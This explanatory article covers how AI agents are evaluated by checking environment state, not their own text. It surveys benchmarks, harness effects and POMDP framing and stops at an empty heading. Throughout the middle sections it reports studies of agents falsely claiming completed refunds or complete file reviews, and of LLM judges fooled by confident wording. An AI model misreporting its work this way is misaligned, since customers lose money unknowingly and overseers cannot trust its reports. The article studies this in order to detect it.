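# Evaluating AI agents by their actions, memory and checking when information is partial and feedback is late

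## What does it mean to evaluate an agent and not its text?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as looking up a booking or editing a file, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and operate websites. Evaluating an agent means finding out whether it did what someone asked. The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence of this.

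*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an agent that responds to an airline customer's refund request by reporting a "refund of $686 processed to your card", although the airline's database holds no record of any refund. The reply may be polite, clear and well written, but the customer has not received the money and may not discover this for days.

### One refund, step by step

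For example, a customer might write that the airline owes them money because of a flight change. The model correctly calls a lookup tool, and the booking system returns the fare and the card on file. The model asks the customer to confirm, and the customer says yes. The model then writes its closing message without calling the tool that issues refunds.

The *environment* is the system the agent acts on, here the airline's booking and payment records together with the customer in the chat. Its *state* is everything true of it at a given moment, including the absence of a refund entry. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent, and it may be wrong or out of date. In this run the agent saw the fare and the card number but not the contents of the refund table, because it never requested them. The *harness* is the software around the model. It supplies the airline's policy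 and the list of tools, passes each tool's reply back to the model, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and ends the run. The *trajectory* is the record of every action and observation in the run, in order.

A *verifier* is any procedure outside the agent that decides whether the task was done. It can be a database query, a software test or a second language model that reads the conversation, in which case the usual name is *LLM judge*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, sketches a test for a refund agent that combines several verifiers:

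- An LLM judge reads the conversation for empathy, a clear explanation and an answer grounded in the refund policy.
- A query of the final records looks for a resolved ticket and a processed refund.
- A search of the trajectory looks for calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation.
- A limit caps the conversation at ten turns.

The airline agent could satisfy the judge and stay under ten turns. But it would fail the query of the records and the search for a refund call, neither of which depends on how the closing message reads. Advani found that LLM judges do tend to take confident closing language as a sign that the work is done.

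### Why the model alone is not the thing tested

Suppose the airline's harness trimmed error messages out of tool replies to save space. The model could then call the refund tool and fail without receiving any sign of the failure. If it reported success, a test would record a false report that had little to do with the model's skill. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) therefore use a configured system as their unit of analysis. It has four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. In the refund case, the airline delegates authority by letting the agent move its money, and the customer bears the result. Zhu and Cai also ask that evidence of success come from "outside the model's own narrative".

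How much the harness matters in practice is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, the harness often accounts for more of the difference in scores than the model does, among models of similar strength. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points under the standardised harness.

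The gaps are wider on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed a threefold gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same two features.

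In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three production coding harnesses and reran unchanged setups as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and rerunning an unchanged setup also changed 13%. Some pairings did show real effects, in both directions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with another.

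*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models with three harnesses on 642 tasks. It attributes 2.7% of the variance in outcomes to the model and 0.3% to the harness. Zhang and colleagues had said in advance that an experiment in which outcomes varied more across models than across harnesses would count against their thesis. This seems to be such an experiment, but it is not conclusive because it covers only three open-weight models and one kind of task.

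The two sets of results are compatible if the choice of harness matters little when each harness gives the model what the task needs, but matters a great deal when one leaves out something, such as the model's earlier reasoning. This is an interpretation that nobody has tested directly across both kinds of task. Either way, a model's score means little unless the harness is specified, as *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, concluded after finding that the better harness changed from model to model.

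### Acting on partial information

The airline agent sees only the replies to its calls, not the database itself, and has to choose its next action based on those replies. The standard mathematical description of this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how that state came about. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, described POMDPs for artificial intelligence with the example of a robot that has a map of an office building but sometimes mistakes one corridor for another. The same components describe an airline agent handling refunds.

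| Component | General meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world could be | Booking and payment records, with or without a refund entry; what the customer wants and has not yet mentioned |
| Actions | What the agent can do | Look up a booking, issue a refund, send a message |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | A refund call usually creates an entry and sometimes fails |
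| Observations | What can reach the agent | A tool's reply, an error, the customer's next message |
| Observation probabilities | The chance of each observation, given the action and the state it led to | After a successful refund the tool usually confirms it, but the connection may drop |
| Reward | A number for each state and action, whose long-run total the agent should maximise | 1 at the end of the run if the records are right and the customer has the facts they need, otherwise 0 |

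Sending a message counts as an action like any other. Telling a customer "Your refund has been paid" changes what the customer thinks, but only a call to the refund tool can change the payment records.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test along these lines, with a retail shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database, and the customer cannot see the agent's tool calls either, so the customer cannot catch a false report by reading the chat. The database tools behave predictably, and the uncertainty comes from what the customer writes next.

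The reward is the product of two checks, each scored 0 or 1. The final database must be identical to the one correct outcome, and the agent's replies must contain the required information. In one task, a customer returns a water bottle and wants to know how much money two different choices would save. To score 1, the agent must record the return with the refund going to the right card, make no other change to the database, and state the amounts 54.04 and 41.64 somewhere in its replies. An agent would score 0 if it announced the return without making it, or made the return but left out the amounts. Yao and colleagues concede that a score of 1 does not prove the agent behaved well, because it could have issued the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

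Real customers can also act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom help desk where the simulated customer has tools too and can, for example, switch off airplane mode on a phone the agent cannot touch. Each side has its own actions and partial view. The equivalent at the refund desk would be a customer who opens a banking app to check for the refund.

Here, a *belief* is a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. It is a standard for how sure the agent should be, and it applies to a language model even if the model doesn't store these probabilities.

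Suppose the agent did call the refund tool, but the connection dropped before a reply arrived. If seven in ten calls that drop this way still go through, the agent should assign a 70% probability to the state with a refund entry and 30% to the state without one. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that acting on the single most probable state is not good enough in general. Here, an agent that did so would tell the customer that the refund had gone through, and it would be wrong in three cases out of ten. An agent that kept track of its uncertainty would query the refund record before writing anything, which takes a few seconds and leaves the database unchanged. In a POMDP, an action's value depends on both what it changes and what it reveals, so the agent can compare checking directly with other actions.

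### What language tests would pick up

Most earlier tests of language models had no environment to inspect, and a grader scored only the model's answer to a prompt. Some scores measure how much the answer overlaps with reference texts. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with human translations. If the reference reply at the refund desk were "Your refund of $686 has been processed", the false message would score close to the maximum.

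Exam-style tests such as MMLU, a 2020 collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, measure knowledge. A similar exam on the airline's rules could show that the model knows which fares are refundable. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the model refunded this fare.

A third approach collects human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, people vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. A voter comparing "your refund has been paid" with "I could not issue the refund and am passing you to a colleague" might well prefer the first, and could not tell from the screen that it was false.

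Even tests of task-oriented dialogue, the direct predecessors of the refund desk, were limited to text at first, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026). Language scores are still useful for agents because the customer needs a clear reply with the right amount in it, which is why τ-bench checks the replies as well as the database. But these scores don't measure whether the agent issued the refund.

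### Three ways to lose a refund

Armesto and Kolb wrote in April 2026, in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, that agents are increasingly judged by whether they can "act, remember, and verify under partial observability, delay, and strategic observation". "Strategic observation" means that onlookers may exploit what an agent's behaviour reveals. The refund case has no such onlookers, but it does have delay, since a refund that an airline issues today may take days to appear on a card statement. The paper is a perspective and research agenda based on a comparison with squirrels that bury food and must find it again, so the quoted claim describes a direction in the field and is not a measurement. The survey by Yehudai and colleagues supports that description, as they also call for evaluation that goes beyond textual output to sequences of decisions in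 changing environments.

Each of the three verbs has a matching failure, and any of them could produce the airline's missing refund.

An agent may understand a request and still take the **wrong action**. For example, it may call the tool that changes a booking instead of the one that issues refunds, or it may refund another customer's booking.

**Wrong memory.** Early in a long conversation, the agent plans to issue the refund. The harness later compresses the conversation, and the summary lists the refund as completed. The agent then works from this false record, and its closing message is consistent with it.

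In a **missing check** failure, the agent calls the right tool for the right booking, but the call fails or returns an unclear reply. The agent then writes to the customer without doing the one lookup that would show that no refund exists.

In each version, the customer can receive the same sentence while their own booking shows no refund. Checking the final database would correctly fail all three runs, but an evaluator would need the trajectory to distinguish a bad summary from a skipped lookup. The repair depends on the cause, since clearer tool descriptions may help with the wrong call but won't fix a summary that records a refund nobody issued.

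## How often does a confident report hide undone work?

Two studies from 2026 measured how often agents falsely report what they have done. Advani compared what customer-service and coding agents reported with the final state of the environment. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents wrote about a review with the record of the files they had opened. False reports were common in both studies, though the rates depend heavily on the task and on which runs are counted.

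A *completion claim* is an agent's statement that it has finished the task. A *false success* is a completion claim that the state of the environment contradicts. An *honest failure* is a failure that the agent admits, so the customer doesn't get a refund but knows it.

### Customer service and personal apps

Advani took 9,876 trajectories from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, which covers airline, retail and telecom customer service. They came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's check of the final state marked 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

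Advani searched the closing messages of failed runs for two lists of phrases to find the runs that ended in a completion claim. One list held claims such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The other held admissions and handovers such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". Advani classified the 616 runs that matched only the first list as false successes, the 753 that matched only the second as honest failures, and the 361 that matched both or neither as ambiguous.

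To check the labels, human annotators classified 200 of the clear cases before seeing how the phrase search had labelled them. They agreed with the search on 91.5%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. That is good agreement, but the sample left out the ambiguous runs. Depending on how those are classified, false successes could make up 36% to 56% of the failures. The phrase search also shows only that the agent claimed something, not that the claim was false. If an agent cancelled the right booking but refunded the wrong card, the run would fail, even though the sentence "your booking has been cancelled" would be true.

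The second source of data was AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents handle email, payments, music and shopping through simulated apps. The agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so Advani did not need to interpret any wording. Automated tests then check the state of the apps. Two of the four harnesses wrote "success" every time they finished, so Advani dropped them, along with runs that stopped without writing a status. In 1,425 of the 1,879 remaining runs that failed the tests, the agent had reported success.

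| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, as a share of failed runs | As a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two harnesses | 3,510 | 1,879 with an explicit status | 75.8% | about 41% |

The last column is calculated from Advani's counts and is closer to what a customer would experience. The 75.8% on AppWorld is not the chance that a given run ends in a false report. It also doesn't describe current agents, because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) were already old when Advani analysed them. Someone who relies on completion claims would also want to know what share of those claims are false. That share was 71% on AppWorld and about 7% on τ²-bench, assuming that every successful τ²-bench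 run ended with a completion claim.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can see whether the phone works, so a false claim would soon be contradicted. Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can check the result, and it supplied just 15 false successes. The search may also have missed claims worded for a phone repair. Telecom tasks consist of troubleshooting a device with the customer, but several of the search phrases name bookings, orders or refunds, which belong to the other two domains.

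False successes also varied widely by model, making up 13% of the failures of GPT-5.2 and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In these runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that its action should have worked, without checking whether it had. On AppWorld, the share of failures that were false successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents that falsely reported success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that reported failure, which suggests that many of the agents reporting false success stopped too soon.

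The pattern also appears outside office software. *From Language to Action* (2026) had language models control a simulated robot and compared each model's assessment of its own success with the state of the simulated world. Every model that failed any trials classed some of those failures as successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 classed every trial as a success.

### Why LLM judges missed it

A company that runs thousands of conversations a day will often have an LLM judge pick out the failures. Advani tested whether this works, using a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The judge gives each run a suspicion score. AUROC is then the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

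AUROC = P(false success scores higher) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

Suppose a judge gives two false successes the scores 0.8 and 0.4, and three true successes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect judge gets 1, random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the judge tends to score true successes higher than false ones. The measure does not depend on how rare false successes are.

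Five judge models read a sample of about 300 τ²-bench runs under five sets of instructions. Some versions gave the judge a checklist or asked it to go through the conversation turn by turn, and others removed the closing message or all of the agent's prose. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, scored 0.64. The same model scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the expected actions.

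Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. When they compared false successes with honest failures, they consistently rated the honest failures as worse, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, although neither kind had completed the task. This is good evidence that wording swayed the judges, but it can't be the only cause of their errors, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Without that message, a judge still has to work out from a long series of tool calls whether the right things changed, and these judges were also poor at that.

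On AppWorld the judges received only the sequence of calls, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani reads this as a second failure, in which judges mistook long and complex sequences of calls for completed work. An AUROC near 0.5 is weak evidence for that reading, because the test set held false successes and honest failures but no true successes. The correct answer to "did the agent complete its task?" was no for all 200 runs, so even a perfect judge would have no reason to rank one group above the other and would score near 0.5. Scores well below 0.5, such as 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist, are more informative, because they mean that the judge tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures.

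All five judges are at least a year older than the strongest current models, so 0.65 is not an upper limit for LLM judges in general.

### Cheap classifiers and a circular label

Much simpler tools did better. Advani counted the words and two-word phrases in each run, gave more weight to those that are rare across runs, and trained standard classifiers on the results to tell false successes from true ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on τ²-bench when no task appeared in both the training and the test data. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a call to a judge.

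The classifier might have learned the list of phrases used to label the false successes. Advani decided which failed runs were false successes by looking for those phrases in the closing message, then trained the classifier on the words of the same message. Every false success therefore contains a listed phrase, but a true success need not.

Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases changed the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939.
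- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, against 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the classifier sees only tool calls, the AUROC was 0.95.

The second control is the most convincing, because a classifier that only copied the phrase list would have failed without the closing message. It doesn't show what the classifier learned instead. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when the test tasks were new, so part of the earlier score probably came from recognising tasks on which agents often fail. The AppWorld control is weaker than it looks because, as in the AppWorld judge test, all 1,879 runs had failed. The classifier learned to tell agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", a difference already recorded in the status field.

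Advani also reports that if people reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of false successes using the classifier's ranking and 13% using the best judge's. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the two ranked samples with very different shares of false successes. Based on the published precision figures, the share was about 7% for the classifier and nearly half for the judge. Even a perfect ranking of the judge's sample would put only about a fifth of its false successes in the top 10%. AUROC is the better comparison, and the classifier is still clearly ahead on it.

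Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline conversations scored only about 0.7 on retail ones, and one trained on retail conversations scored about the same on airline ones. Advani recommends using the classifier to decide which runs a person should look at first, and checking the environment's state directly where the stakes are high.

### Reviews that skipped files

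Smyth and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an agent did the work it reported doing. Their test, OverclaimBench, consists of five file-review tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a sprint plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, all of which fit into the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested. Nothing in the set-up blocks the agent from reading them.

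The experiment covered twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, mostly with 20 runs per task, for 1,140 runs in total. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses. A program then searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines had reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

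The prompt had asked each agent to report how it scoped its review. An LLM judge, this time supplied with the list of touched and untouched files, sorted the reports on the 774 incomplete reviews:

- 19.6% admitted that the review was partial.
- 52.8% were explicit overclaims, which stated that the agent had read everything.
- 27.5% were omissions. They made no false statement about coverage but did not disclose the gap.

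Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all runs. A reader can detect an explicit overclaim by checking the sentence against the trajectory, but an omission leaves no false sentence to check, so the reader has to notice that something is missing. In 100 runs, Claude Opus 5 produced 36 explicit overclaims and no omissions, while Grok-4.6 produced 8 explicit overclaims and 54 omissions. A test that counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as far more honest, although more of its reports were misleading.

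The researchers had planted defects, such as a payments function that checks permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents that touched every file failed to report 32.4% of these defects. The share was 42.0% in runs with an omission and 58.2% in runs with an explicit overclaim. But it was highest, at 76.8%, in runs where the agent admitted that its review was partial, so overclaiming doesn't cause the misses. Agents miss defects mainly because they haven't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the evidence had reached them and 1.8% when some or all of it had not. But an overclaim removes the warning that would prompt someone else to look.

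Another experiment shows why the choice of denominator matters. Smyth and colleagues compared requiring six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are extra copies of the agent working on a portion of the files, with forbidding it. With subagents, the share of planted defects in the reports rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among incomplete reviews, though, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Reporting seems to have become less honest by that measure, but the total number of misleading reports a user would have received fell from roughly 276 to 183.

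These rates come from demanding tasks, which the researchers refined mainly against Claude Opus. They built large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent went against what its user wanted. Because that figure is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions, it shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

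It is not settled why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the work was done, but they did not test this directly. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and trained later models on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change but were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

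### The case for testing language and knowledge

Evaluators still need to read what an agent writes to distinguish an admitted failure from a false claim of success. A check of the final state scores both as zero, but the customer knows to call again only if the agent admits the failure. A review of only half the files is also useful if the report names the files left out.

Tests of language and knowledge are also easier to run, because they need no simulated airline or working code repository, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) estimate that one task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, costs about $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $0.006 for a question from the MMLU exam.

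Song and colleagues then asked whether cheap questions can predict how models score on expensive agent tasks. From 19 benchmarks that involve no agent, they picked the 100 questions whose results best tracked models' known scores on a given agent benchmark, and fitted a linear formula to predict those scores. To test the method, they left out one of 14 models, chose the questions and fitted the formula using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model and for four agent benchmarks. The average error was 3.8 percentage points. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.81. The method cost less than 1% as much as a full agent evaluation.

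This is a strong result for a developer deciding which of several models to test fully. But of the 100 questions the method chose for SWE-bench Verified, 65 tested image understanding, even though the agent in that benchmark edits code and needs no images. Those questions were useful because they separated strong models from weaker ones, and stronger models also tend to fix more bugs.

Other work supports the idea that much of the correlation reflects general strength. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one statistical factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component accounts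 for about half the variation in scores. A second component, which is only borderline significant, separates agentic tasks from mathematics and vision.

The closest comparison with checked outcomes comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* by Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026). They placed models in small teams where, for example, a colleague pushes for an unsafe shortcut or has left behind falsified work, and used code to check how each task ended. Across 17 models, the teamwork scores correlated more strongly with knowledge than with people's preferences between chat answers. The correlation was 0.92 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 0.76 with scores from the voting site LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

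Not every study finds such a link:

- *APTBench* (2025) compared exam, mathematics and coding scores of models before their final training with the agent scores of the finished versions. The correlations were weak and mostly negative.
- *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of the visual understanding that agents need, has a rank correlation of only 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
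- *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that tests of reading long documents hardly predicted how ten models did as agents in coding and tool use.

Differences in the range of models tested probably explain much of the disagreement. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises correlations. Most of the models in *APTBench* scored between 80 and 90 on the exam and mathematics tests, so their scores differed too little to predict much. Narrowing the range has a similar effect in Wu and colleagues' data, where keeping only the six models with the highest exam scores changes the correlation from 0.92 to about −0.3. Six models are far too few to establish a negative link, but the exam would not help a buyer choose among the best models. Small samples can also overstate a correlation. In *Safety, or Just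 Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one agent-safety measure and MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

An overall correlation can also hide the behaviour that matters most here. In one part of the teamwork test, the model takes over from a weaker model that cheated or wrote a false record. To pass, it must check the work, repair it and report truthfully. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest exam score of the 17 models, 61.4%, but passed 64% of these tests, while Grok 4.7 scored 43.1% on the exam and passed 86%.

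### From a model's average to a single run

Suppose these correlations were perfect, and the airline could predict from an exam score that a model would handle exactly 85 of every 100 refund requests correctly. The airline could use that prediction to choose a supplier or decide how many staff should handle complaints, but it still could not tell which 15 customers were missing their money.

The exam score is the same for all 100 runs because they all use the same model. If it were used to detect false success, every failed run would tie with every successful one, and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5, below even the weak judges at their best. A better exam wouldn't change this, because the correlation is across models and the customer is asking about differences between runs of one model.

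Advani's classifiers could extract some information from the closing message because it varies from run to run. But the same message can follow a paid refund or a missing one, so the airline also needs evidence that differs between the two cases, such as the tool's reply or the entry in the refund table.

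## What do existing agent benchmarks measure?

An agent benchmark provides an environment that a program can inspect after every run, which the airline lacked. The main benchmarks use code repositories and terminals, websites and desktops, services with simulated customers, research questions, office documents, and games with unfamiliar rules. Almost all of them test whether the agent's actions produced the right result. They differ more in what they hide from the agent, how much it has to remember, and when it learns whether it succeeded.

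### Code and terminals

SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses real problems that people reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent receives a report and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It can open any file, edit the code and run it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some should pass only if the problem is gone, and others check that existing features still work.

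SWE-bench Verified keeps only tasks that human reviewers checked. SWE-bench Pro is harder, and its 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories often require hours of work and edits to several files. The early scores are outdated. An agent in the SWE-agent harness solved 12.5% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench (Zhu and Cai), and the first models tested on SWE-bench Pro solved less than 25% (Yehudai et al.). Claude Opus 4.5, which is itself about a year old, later scored 55.4% in Claude Code.

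In Terminal-Bench, the agent types commands into a Linux system to complete 89 varied tasks, and tests then check the system's final state. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that top agents finish most of these tasks within an hour, and introduces a benchmark of much longer projects. Its 20 tasks include porting the Kubernetes server software to another programming language and writing a C compiler. The paper estimates that each task would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. The median run has 2,347 steps, compared with 824 on Terminal-Bench and 187 on SWE-bench.

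One of the tasks is to build a workplace chat service like Slack that runs across several servers. The agent starts with written instructions, a prepared Linux system and some visible checks that it can run any number of times. It might write the message store first, run the checks, fix what fails, and move on to the web page where people read and write messages. After a few hours, its first design decisions are thousands of lines back in the record, and the harness may have replaced them with a summary. The agent is not told the time limit.

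Scoring starts once the agent submits its work or runs out of time. Hidden tests send 129 kinds of request to the service, connect to it 11 times through an older chat protocol, and check three times how it handles a crash. A second AI agent then tests the finished product with a mouse and keyboard, because usability is hard to test automatically. The score is the lower of the two results, so a service that passes every automated test still fails if its send button doesn't work.

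Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, and none solved more than 30%. The combinations included Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and seven models in an open-source harness called Terminus 2. Laboratories have released stronger models since the study appeared in June 2026, so the best current models would probably exceed 30%.

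The study also shows that it is hard to tell from a pass rate how well an agent checks its work. GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. It chose poor self-checking for only 4.0% of them, compared with 41.6% for code that did not work and 31.4% for running out of time. But it also marked 99.6% of them as showing some weakness in validation, meaning that better testing by the agent could plausibly have exposed the defect. The 99.6% figure is not very informative, because almost any program that fails a hidden test will look poorly tested afterwards. The 4.0% figure is also doubtful, because each run could be assigned only one main cause.

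Token counts also make the memory demands easy to overestimate. An average run used 27.2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than any model can take in at once. But the models wrote only about 0.5% of them, and most of the rest were instructions and earlier tool results that the harness resent at each step. With GPT-5.5, the median run used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex CLI, so a token count depends on the harness at least as much as on the task.

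The runs in which the Terminus 2 harness had to summarise earlier work give better evidence of strain on memory. None of the 71 scored runs with a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of those without one. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have passed. The summaries may have lost something important, but the harness may also have had to summarise mostly in runs that were already going badly.

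### Websites, desktops and apps

WebArena (2023) gives the agent working copies of several websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for managing code. A task might be to find an order or to post a message in the right forum. The agent sees one page at a time and has to navigate to reach others. Depending on the task, the verifier compares a short answer with the correct one or checks the site for the intended change.

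OSWorld (2024) extends this to a whole desktop computer, where the agent looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. Tasks include changing a setting, editing a spreadsheet and moving data between programs. A script written for each task then checks the resulting files and settings. This catches an agent that saved a file in the wrong folder, but usually not one that saved the right file and also deleted another that the script doesn't check.

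In the original studies, the best agents completed 14.41% of tasks on WebArena and under 12.2% on OSWorld, compared with 78.24% and 72.4% for people. By the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, the best results were 74.3% and 66.3%, according to an updated article by the software vendor Adaline (2025). These newer results are close to the human scores, but they are several months old and reported without naming the harness. They show how much agents have improved since the original studies but are a poor basis for comparing two models.

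In AppWorld (2024), whose runs Advani also analysed, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps instead of using a screen. The apps hold the data of about 100 fictitious people. A task might require the agent to work out who owes what for a shared dinner and request the right payment from each friend. The tests check that the agent made the required changes and no unwanted ones. In the original study by Trivedi and colleagues, GPT-4o solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the harder ones.

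### Simulated customers

In τ-bench, the simulated customer reveals their wishes gradually, so the agent may learn only near the end of the conversation that the money should go on a different card. The agent must also follow the company's written rules throughout. Yao and colleagues are concerned that the score can miss breaches of those rules. Yehudai and colleagues share this concern and add that the score also misses errors in the dialogue.

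In the telecom part of τ²-bench, the agent has to ask the customer to read out the phone's settings and try changes one at a time. Unusually for these benchmarks, the customer can then report whether the phone works while the agent can still respond.

Early agents struggled with this kind of work. According to LLM Agents Survey's *Evaluation & Benchmarks*, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks and was inconsistent when it repeated the same task. Advani's counts of τ²-bench runs imply average success rates of 78% for both airline and retail tasks and 89% for telecom tasks. Those runs used models from around the end of 2025, so the best current agents should do better.

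### Research questions and office work

GAIA consists of 466 questions at three levels of difficulty. Most are conceptually simple for a person but take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, opening a file and doing a calculation. One question is how many people a US government website lists as enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients in early 2018.

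The agent might begin with a web search, find several trials on acne and open the official register to narrow them down by date. The trial's page may list both a planned and an actual number of participants, and the answer must be the actual number. The agent has to keep track of the conditions while reading several long pages, and then write "90". The verifier only compares this short answer with the correct one.

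This makes grading easy and consistent, but an agent that misread the dates and opened a different trial with 90 participants would get full marks. The agent also changes nothing outside its own notes, so it can't cause damage and has no effects to confirm. GAIA therefore tests search and reasoning with tools more than it tests action. Adaline, citing the 2026 AI Index, gives the best score as 74.5%. *Agent benchmarks*, a set of notes by the developer waggertron, gives about 74.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Princeton researchers run. The two figures probably describe the same result.

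OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests office work that has no single correct answer. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief, a sales forecast or a nursing care plan. The model receives the request and any reference files and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

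The best model at launch matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. The experts can notice weaknesses that a program would miss, such as an unconvincing argument. But the test leaves out the parts of the job where a client might answer a question halfway through, ask for a second draft, or eventually find out whether a sales forecast was right.

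### Games with unknown rules

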